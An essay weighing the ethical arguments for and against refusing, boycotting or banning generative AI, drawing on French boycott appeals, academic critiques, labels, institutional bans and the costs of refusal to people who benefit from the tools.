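*Why I don't use generative AI*, a March 2026 essay by a programmer in academia, adds an argument about influence. The writer is now in the minority at work and feels pressure to try language models when colleagues talk about using them. The writer calls this a "mass effect" and doesn't want to add to it. The writer argues that hiding AI use deceives readers, but disclosing it signals endorsement, and nobody can explain their personal ethics in full with every disclosure. So even a perfectly ethical user of a perfectly ethical model might lead a colleague to start paying a harmful company $200 a month.

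Kagan also mentions the example that a purchase sets for others, and says it may be decisive. Suppose each new user leads, on average, half a person to start, who leads half as many again, and so on. One user then accounts for two users in total, counting the first (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2). That doubles Martin's 1.3 kilograms, which is still only about as much as a chicken dinner or two. The effect would be much bigger if each user brought in more than one other, but that couldn't go on for long, because there are only so many people left to persuade.

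The argument applies more strongly to people whom others watch, such as teachers and senior programmers, and it applies to Owen if he talks about his model at work. It hardly applies to someone who asks for a recipe and tells nobody. But a colleague who uses AI for one task, and explains why she won't use it for the rest, may persuade more heavy users than a refuser they have stopped listening to. The writer doesn't claim to have arguments that would convince colleagues, and admits to consuming chocolate, coffee and cod despite thinking it unethical.

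Bowman thinks that some individual uses of a model are innocent, but that any act which gives the AI industry more power is wrong, because the industry uses its power to harm people. He doubts that paying for a subscription does this. Investors and lenders keep the companies going, he says, and most subscriptions seem to lose them money, so the industry would have as much power as now even if everyone boycotted it. He thinks people empower it when they praise the technology uncritically, repeat the companies' claims or spread their products through a workplace. He has no qualms about local models like Owen's.

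Bowman's point about the boycott is hard to believe. Investors put money into AI companies because they expect customers to pay later, and they would stop if every customer left. In an addendum he accepts that usage figures may encourage further investment, and calls the point "pretty compelling". This concession damages his position more than he admits. He holds that an act which causes harm is wrong however small the harm, and he refuses to weigh harms against benefits. If Martin's questions add even slightly to a harmful power, Martin acts wrongly every time he asks one when he has an alternative, however useful the answers are. Bowman holds people responsible only for reasonably foreseeable consequences, so he could say that such a small effect doesn't count, but he has already foreseen it himself.

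A better position would keep the distinction but weigh harms, because some acts empower the industry far more than others. A manager who orders three hundred people to use a chatbot does more for the company that sells it than Joan does by obeying.

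## From objections to rejecting the technology outright

Someone can accept that AI companies took books without asking, underpaid labellers and polluted the air in Memphis, and still use a chatbot every day, much as people who deplore child labour on cocoa farms still eat chocolate. These objections are to the way people have built and run generative AI. To conclude that nobody should build or use it, one must also hold that no acceptable version exists or is likely to.

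Refusers defend that premise in three ways. Some think the faults are inherent in the technology, just as the fine fibres that make asbestos useful also cause cancer. Others think the faults could be corrected but won't be. Similarly, tusks from elephants that died of old age are unobjectionable, but buyers couldn't tell them from poached ones, so in 1989 governments agreed to ban the international ivory trade. A third group argues that many complaints together justify refusal, though none would alone.

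### Faults built into the technology

AgoraVox's *Plaidoyer pour un label Sans-IAg* (2026), in which French scientists call for a label on work made without generative AI, gives what it calls the most common reason for refusing the technology entirely. On this view, generative AI is a technical system inseparable from the pillage of creative work, the exploitation of data workers and a vast, energy-intensive infrastructure, rather than a neutral tool with good and bad uses.

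Taken literally, this is false, because researchers have trained models on openly licensed text, and some models run on a laptop. But those models are much weaker than the leading ones, and the claim may be true of models good enough to compete. In a 1980 essay, the political theorist Langdon Winner distinguished technologies that require a particular social order from those that merely suit one. He thought an atom bomb needs a strict chain of command, whereas a solar panel is compatible with almost any arrangement. Training a leading model does seem to require a huge concentration of money, chips and text, but running one doesn't, as Owen, the hypothetical user with a model at home, shows. The need for scraped text also seems to be weakening, judging by the openly licensed models of 2025.

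In *Resisting AI* (2022), Dan McQuillan, a lecturer at Goldsmiths, University of London, argues that machine learning sorts people by correlations that nobody can explain to them, and that institutions short of money use the results to decide whom to exclude. He thinks a fairer or more accurate system would still take decisions away from the people they affect. He wants councils of workers and local people to decide which technologies to adopt, and has since called for "decomputing", which includes shrinking the computing infrastructure.

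McQuillan's book came out a few months before ChatGPT and is mainly about programs that score and classify people. Its argument applies well to an office that has a chatbot summarise asylum claims, but it has little bearing on someone who asks for a recipe, or on a painter who uses AI because they can no longer hold a brush. The fault he describes appears only where an institution uses the output to make decisions about people, whereas asbestos is dangerous in every roof.

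### Faults that nobody will correct

Olivia Guest, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, and her colleagues compare AI with tobacco, combustion engines and social media in *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia* (2025). People adopted those products without enough scrutiny, or had them imposed, while scientists helped or kept quiet. Guest and her colleagues want universities to counter the AI industry's marketing and to protect critical thinking and academic freedom from its products.

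Tobacco is their best example, because the companies spent decades denying what they knew about cancer. Combustion engines are a mixed example, because governments did completely end the sale of leaded petrol for cars, but it took about a century. Oil companies began adding lead in the 1920s, and the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped in 2021.

Hiatus, a coalition of more than twenty French organisations including the human rights league LDH and the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, gives the pessimism a political basis. Le Monde (2025) published its founding manifesto, *L'IA contre les droits humains, sociaux et environnementaux*, in February of that year. The coalition accuses the European Union's AI Act of promoting a booming market while passing for effective regulation, and complains of repeated calls to flood the sector with public money. If governments are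 paying to multiply the faults they ought to correct, it is naive to wait for correction. In June 2026, according to Ground News' *IA Generative* (2026), France released €655 million to speed up the use of AI in the state.

The fate of a French copyright bill partly supports them. Sénat's *Présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels par les fournisseurs d'IA* explains that national talks between rightsholders and AI companies had failed to produce a shared solution. Senators then proposed that the law should presume a company had used a work where there were serious signs that it had. The Senate passed the bill, and in April 2026 *Appel à mobilisation face à l'IA générative* (2026), from the French authors' society Scam, told members of the lower house that they would decide whether it survived. In June the president's party tabled more than 100 amendments to the bill's single article.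 *IA : qui veut empêcher la protection des artistes ?* (2026), from Adami, which collects performers' royalties, called this obstruction and expected the bill to go undebated. Bothorel (2026), in *Amendement N°12*, proposed deleting the article but granted that it addressed a real issue.

Adami has a stake in the bill, and one stalled bill doesn't show that correction is impossible. Anthropic's settlement with authors and the Hollywood writers' strike show that pressure sometimes works. Some faults are probably easier to correct than others, since companies can pay for books more easily than anyone can restore a translator's lost career.

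A forecast also justifies only a provisional refusal. People who refuse AI because companies haven't changed can reasonably demand that they change, but should return to the technology when they do. The ivory ban made sense because buyers couldn't tell legal ivory from poached ivory. But at least when developers publish their training data, people can tell models trained on openly licensed text from those trained on pirated novels, and refuse only the latter.

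Hiatus demands democratic control and a "drastic limitation" of uses rather than abolition, and it leaves open whether some applications serve the public interest. Bortzmeyer, a French network engineer, objects that the coalition's charges apply to digital technology in general, yet it presents them as if things had gone fairly well until AI arrived. He adds that enthusiasts make the same mistake when they treat AI as a complete break with the past. If he is right, the remedy for much of what Hiatus dislikes is to limit the power of large technology companies, whether or not they sell AI.

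### Adding up smaller reasons

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that "AI" is a marketing term for many different kinds of automation. They list the harms, deny most of the advertised benefits and encourage readers to refuse and ridicule the products. When asked whether people should boycott generative AI, Bender said that a boycott suggests organised political action, "and sure, why not?", according to Kritik Bakis' *Nobody wants a robot to read them a story!*.

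Adding up objections to generative AI overstates the case against it if the same reason is counted twice. The objections that it steals work and that it treats expression as raw material, for instance, may both come down to a lack of consent. The objections must also apply to the same act. Abusive images made with one company's software don't count against a translation made with another's, unless using the second company's software supports the first.

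Benefits count too, and they vary far more than the harms. Suppose we give Martin's 30 short questions a day one point against for emissions, three for supporting a company that wronged authors and one for the example he sets. If the convenience is worth four points to him, he ought to stop. A blind man who asks the same chatbot 30 questions a day about his post has the same five points against him, but he may gain fifty. The numbers are arbitrary, but with any sensible ones we would reach different answers for the two men. We can decide which uses to give up by adding up reasons, but to reject the whole technology we need an argument that we can't have the good uses without the bad.

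Societies do sometimes ban a technology for nearly everyone because a few people misuse it. After a man shot dead sixteen children and their teacher in Dunblane in 1996, Britain banned almost all private handguns. Nearly every owner was harmless, but no test could reliably identify the dangerous ones. In generative AI, the closest parallel to those dangerous owners is the makers of sexual deepfakes, since they can use models that anyone can download. But a government can ban those pictures, and the apps that advertise them, without restricting a program that reads letters aloud.

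Bender and Hanna's low estimate of the benefits has also held up poorly. The mathematician Cédric Villani, who won a Fields Medal in 2010, said in December 2026 that AI had upended mathematics and taught a good lesson to a community that thought itself immune. He is critical of the industry. According to La Brèche (2026), he wants the tools to belong to everyone instead of a few capitalist companies, which suggests he considers them useful.

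### Boycotts and objectors

About 150 French public figures called for a boycott of generative AI in Le Monde on 18 June 2026. Senator Alexandre Basquin started the appeal, according to *Intelectuais franceses denunciam a IA por buscar rebaixar o ser humano* (Araújo, 2026). Clubic's *Près de 150 personnalités appellent au boycott de l'IA générative* (2026) lists among the signatories the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux, the comics artist Enki Bilal and the former culture minister Françoise Nyssen. More than a thousand journalists, teachers and cultural workers signed another call that month, according to PulseAugur's *Professionals call for boycott of generative AI*.

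The fullest account of the signatories' reasons comes from an opponent, Carbon (2026), in *Quand les gauchistes veulent boycotter l'intelligence artificielle !*. The signatories feared the loss of millions of jobs and damage to young people's ability to think. They also said that data centres take clean electricity that other sectors need to give up fossil fuels, which is a better argument than the usual one about the emissions from answering a single question.

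Their call was limited to consumer products and, as Ground News records, to people who aren't forced to use them. So Joan, whose manager requires her to draft reports with AI, could sign it with a clear conscience. The signatories also wanted legislators to act but chose not to wait for them.

Carbon replies that this is the precautionary principle, which he calls the greatest brake on innovation, and that France would take a grave risk by reining in AI at home. But in French constitutional law, that principle binds public authorities. A novelist who gives up ChatGPT does not restrain anyone's innovation, and neither do readers who follow her example.

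In November 2026 several hundred scientists asked French doctoral schools to ban generative AI from the writing of theses. La Relève et La Peste's *Des centaines de scientifiques appellent au boycott de l'IA générative* (2026) reports that their central argument was that a doctorate exists to teach research skills, which candidates don't learn if they hand over the writing. The scientists also cited pillaged works, data centres, exploited labellers and the politics of the companies' leaders.

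Like Chiang's warning to students, the central argument would still hold if all those faults were corrected, but it doesn't apply to people who have finished their training. The ban may also be too broad. A candidate writing in her third language loses little of her training by having a model correct her prepositions, but the ban would apply to both her and a candidate who generates a chapter.

Other academics have asked for an exemption. The University of Montpellier's *IAg* describes a December 2025 manifesto, launched by members of the Toulouse political ecology group Atécopol, whose signatories declare "conscientious objection" to the deployment of generative AI in their institutions. They borrow the term from pacifists, who traditionally ask the state to excuse them from fighting even if it keeps its army. Labourdette, in *The Dead End of Digital Conscientious Objection*, answers that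 the position rests on the fiction that people can stand outside these technologies and keep their integrity intact. But armies protect pacifists too, and most of us still think pacifists shouldn't have to fight. An exemption needs only a serious conviction and another way to get the work done, and a teacher who won't use a chatbot to mark essays can mark them herself.

### Labels and bans

The French plea for a "Sans-IAg" label, meaning "without generative AI", is modelled on the "fait maison" logo that French restaurants began to display about ten years ago to show that they cooked on the premises. The scientists like this model because restaurants declare the logo themselves, without a certifying body. They have also endorsed the label used by Splann !, a Breton investigative outlet that does not allow itself to publish generated text, images or sound.

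Restaurants, however, can be caught if they lie. French law has defined "fait maison" ("homemade") since 2014, and an inspector can check the kitchen for a freezer. No one can inspect a novelist's work in this way, and AI detection programs make mistakes. The label would depend almost wholly on trust, which may be enough between a small newspaper and its subscribers but not on Amazon. Awkwardly, the version of the plea on AgoraVox carries an illustration credited to "Pressenza / IA", a press agency and the French abbreviation for AI.

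There is also a complaint of snobbery. *Pourquoi je ne signerai pas la nouvelle charte de la SCAM* (Le Soir, 2025), a refusal to sign an authors' charter, calls ranking works by their degree of "human purity" a romantic fantasy, since machines have shared in creative work for decades. This would be a good objection to a label meant to mark better art, but a label that only shows how someone made a work doesn't rank it, and people who don't care can ignore it.

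Some organisations have gone further and banned AI work. In 2024 the Gentoo project, which maintains a version of the Linux operating system, barred contributions made with AI tools, citing copyright, quality and ethics. Its council said it could reconsider if someone presented a tool without those problems. The science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* refuses machine-written stories, and in 2023 it received so many that it temporarily closed to submissions. In January 2026 the music site Bandcamp banned recordings made wholly or largely by AI.

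None of these bans depends on the view that generative AI should not exist. A magazine can refuse generated stories, just as it can refuse poems, because it is entitled to decide what it prints. Elsewhere, people are still asking institutions to act. Michigan Public's *Authors petition publishers to curtail their use of AI* (2025) reports an open letter from more than 70 writers, and Choppin (2026), in *Festival d'Annecy 2026*, describes another urging the leading animation festival to take a position on generative AI.

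### What refusing costs

*I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* reports interviews with 15 queer artists in the United States, conducted in spring 2024. Eight had never used generative AI and six used it rarely. One had let a language model explain a technical concept to her and felt afterwards that it was "almost a type of betrayal" of writers and artists. Another now shows their work only in person because they don't trust companies to respect an opt-out. This protects the work from scrapers, but it also means that nearly everyone who might have liked it won't see it.

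Only one of the 15 made a living mainly from art, so most risked little income by refusing. Not all of them wanted refusal to be the main response. One wanted artists to concentrate on workers' rights and on regulating how employers use AI, and another thought the fear of replacement would vanish if people didn't have to sell art to live. The researchers recruited through Reddit and Twitter and invited supporters as well as critics, but got mostly critics, so the study gives some artists' reasons for refusing but doesn't show how many refuse.

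La Brèche reports that the musician Laura Operti refused to play pieces she had been hired to perform after discovering that they were AI-generated. She says she has given up her career because of it. Neither she nor the audience would have known if nobody had told her. She may have been wrong to give up so much, but it would be hard to accuse her of merely following a fashion.

### Whether it is too late to refuse

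Cecile argues that a boycott cannot eliminate AI, and she expects regulation to do little better. She knows that this sounds like the industry's warning to get on board or get left behind, but she rejects that warning. She writes that we must adapt "even if we do not need to *adopt*".

The novelist Virginie Despentes said that writers will use AI because it has entered our lives by force. Nadar (2026) calls this resignation in *Les écrivain·e·x, l'IA et les alternatives méconnues*, but also quotes Despentes as saying that she now writes in a notebook, which makes her an exception to her own prediction. Lecture slides from Verimag (2026), a French computing laboratory, list "already here" among the marks of unexamined talk about technology, because people who say it treat the discussion as over before it has begun.

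A practice can be inevitable and still be wrong, as pickpocketing is. Inevitability matters only to people who want to abolish generative AI, because it would be foolish to spend years on an impossible goal instead of achievable ones. But societies have refused or restricted technologies before, with varying success.

| Technology | What people did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Human reproductive cloning | Dozens of countries banned it after the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996 | No confirmed birth of a cloned person, though Chinese researchers announced cloned monkeys in 2018 |
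| Nuclear power in Austria | In 1978 voters narrowly rejected a plant that was already built | The plant never opened; Austria still imports some nuclear electricity |
| Gases that destroy the ozone layer | Governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out | Production almost ended, as manufacturers found substitutes |
| Genetically modified crops | Most EU countries grow none | European farmers feed their animals imported modified soya |
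| Alcohol in the United States | A constitutional ban in 1920 | Widespread smuggling, and repeal in 1933 |

Human cloning shows that "if we can do it, somebody will" is not a law of nature. But cloning was easy to refuse. Hardly anyone wanted a cloned child, and Dolly the sheep was the one success in 277 attempts, so early trials on people would have been horrifying. Countries that abstained lost no advantage to others. Chatbots, by contrast, have an enormous number of willing users, and many governments fear falling behind. Anyone can copy a released model, so a ban on the existing ones would fail as Prohibition did.

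A government could refuse to allow the next generation of frontier models without searching anybody's laptop. Training one takes thousands of specialised chips and the output of a power station, which would be as hard to hide as Austria's reactor. But the country would then import its neighbours' models, as Austria imports its neighbours' nuclear power.

The cloning case also counts against rejecting a technology outright. Most governments that banned human reproductive cloning continued to let scientists clone sheep and cells. They could likewise ban sexual deepfakes or the use of AI to decide asylum claims while allowing other uses of generative AI.

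### What other people would lose

Someone who abstains from generative AI gives up only her own benefits, but abolishing it would take the benefits away from everyone. Suppose a Ukrainian mother brings her feverish baby to a French hospital at three in the morning, when no interpreter is on duty. The doctor uses a chatbot to translate and learns within ten seconds that the child is allergic to penicillin. A human interpreter would be better, but abolishing chatbots wouldn't provide one, and the mother never agreed to give up this help for the sake of other people's principles.

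People who refuse generative AI can fairly reply that many of the medical examples don't involve it. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used software to help read mammograms found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading. The software scores images and doesn't generate text, so someone who rejects chatbots can welcome it. The reply doesn't work for the hospital interpreter, the scientist who has a language model search ten thousand papers, or the model that describes a photograph to a blind person.

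Disabled people appear in this argument more often as examples than as participants. In 2024 the organisers of National Novel Writing Month, an event where people try to draft a novel in November, said that condemning AI outright was partly ableist. Some disabled writers replied that the organisers were using them as an excuse, and members of the event's writers' board resigned. *I Just Don't Want My Work* cites research that complicates both positions. Disabled artists have used generative AI to work in media otherwise closed to them, choosing uses that fit their ethical values, but in a survey of Americans, disabled people had more negative views of AI than other respondents.

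Tali Otmani (2026), in *L'intelligence artificielle générative et la marginalisation des savoirs minoritaires dans l'enseignement supérieur*, uses disability as an example of how AI marginalises minority knowledge, since most training texts are in English and reflect Western views. A tool that gives a disabled student access to a lecture can also misdescribe her condition. This is a reason to train models on better material and to ask disabled people what they want from them. It doesn't show that a student who relies on an AI tool for captions should lose it.

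Critics who cite lost benefits often also say that a boycott is futile because the companies won't notice. If so, the boycott doesn't deprive the mother in the hospital of anything either. Critics can fairly say that abolition would harm the sick, or that abstention changes nothing, but they can't make both objections to the same refuser. The argument from lost benefits is strong against anyone who wants to end the technology but weak against Ernaux's private decision not to use it.

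### Aiming at the wrong itself

The usual alternative to refusing AI is to regulate, license or tax it, which can target particular harms more precisely. A carbon tax of €100 a tonne would add about 13 cents to Martin's year of questions and €37 to a year of heavy use of coding agents. It would not deter someone from asking for a recipe, but it would make people think before running agents they don't need. A customer who leaves every AI company, by contrast, punishes those that pay their labellers well as much as those that don't.

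Each of the other complaints has a matching remedy. Courts could hold clients responsible for their contractors' pay, and companies could buy licences for books. In a statement published by the Assemblée nationale, the French government says it fully supports a market in licences. Laws also bind businesses that would never join a boycott, and they don't depend on the conscience of people too busy to have read about these problems.

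Refusers reply that precise remedies have mostly not been put into practice, and they can cite the French bill as an example. A boycott doesn't need a parliamentary majority, and it may help create one, since legislators notice when Nobel laureates and schoolteachers complain together. Regulation can also include refusal. A separate French appeal, which Le Monde (2025) carried that February, says that everyone must be able to choose the direction in which AI develops, and to refuse developments that don't fit the society they want.

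That leaves the question of who should decide. Operti's group, IA Réveillons-nous, is petitioning for a citizens' convention on AI. In the French climate convention, 150 people chosen by lot heard from experts for months and then made proposals. About as many famous people signed the June call, but it is hard to see why their opinion of chatbots should decide the matter for the rest of the country. People chosen by lot would include both users and refusers, and they would have to hear from both. Parliament weakened much of what the climate convention proposed, so expectations for one on AI should be modest.

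### Customers, workers and influence

Clubic's *Boycotter l'IA, est-ce vraiment la meilleure façon de la combattre ?* (2026) raises the main practical objection to a consumer boycott. The general public is only part of the market, and companies are building AI into search engines, phones and office software, so someone who never opens ChatGPT still uses AI. In *Boycott AI*, Sardina responds by boycotting the companies that he thinks do most to drive the AI economy by adopting the technology. This puts pressure on AI's business customers, but the list soon grows too long for anyone to follow, and Sardina admits he has lost count.

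Evidence on what boycotts achieve is thin. Nobody seems to have measured whether the June call changed how many French people use chatbots. The closest measurement is from the end of February 2026, when OpenAI made an agreement with the American defence department. The analytics firm Sensor Tower recorded almost four times as many American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app in one day as on the day before. Anthropic's Claude rose to the top of Apple's download chart, and within days OpenAI amended the agreement. Customers weren't the only people complaining, so the amendment can't be credited entirely to them. But they had a specific demand and a rival to switch to, whereas people who reject every chatbot have no rival to reward.

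Sales may be the wrong measure of a boycott's effect. The sociologist Brayden King studied boycotts of large American companies and found that a sizeable minority won concessions, and that press coverage mattered more than lost revenue because managers feared for their reputations. A Nobel laureate who cancels a free account doesn't reduce OpenAI's revenue, but her decision does attract press coverage.

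Unlike customers, workers can refuse to supply the material used to train AI. *Je refuse de former l'IA qui va me remplacer* describes individuals and unions who won't hand over their voices, texts or faces because they would be helping to build their own replacement. The article objects that they also give up control over the quality of what the AI produces, though a dubbing actor might fairly answer that she doesn't want its output to be good.

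A similar objection to refusers in general is that by leaving they lose their say in how people build AI. Oldemburgo de Mello (2026) makes this charge in the title of *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most*. The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) helps to judge it. He pointed out that when a school declines, the parents who care most about quality may be the first to take their children away, and the school loses the people who would have complained loudest. But he also thought that complaints carry more weight when the person making them could leave.

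How much influence someone loses by refusing therefore depends on how much they had. An engineer at an AI company who resigns over training data may give up a real chance to change it, and a university that refuses to buy gives up its chance to negotiate terms. Nina's $20 subscription never gave her that kind of influence. She may even gain some by cancelling, if enough others cancel with her and say why.

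People who refuse to use generative AI can still discuss it, as the signatories in Le Monde did, but their criticism risks falling out of date. A critic who last tried a chatbot in 2023 and still says it can't do arithmetic will lose the argument to anyone who has used one this week, and people may dismiss her sound objections too. She can avoid this without using the models regularly, but she needs to keep up with what they can do.
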